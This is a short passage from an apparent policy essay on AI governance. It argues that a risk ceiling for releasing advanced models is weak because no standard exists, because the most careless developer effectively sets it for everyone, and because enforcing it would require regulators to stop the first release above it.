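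The ceiling is the weakest part of the procedure. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should publish advanced models, let alone an agreed number for acceptable risk. Even if there were such a number, the ceiling would restrain only the developers that accept it, and the most careless developer could in effect raise it for everybody. Regulators could prevent this only by stopping the first release above the ceiling, wherever it happened.
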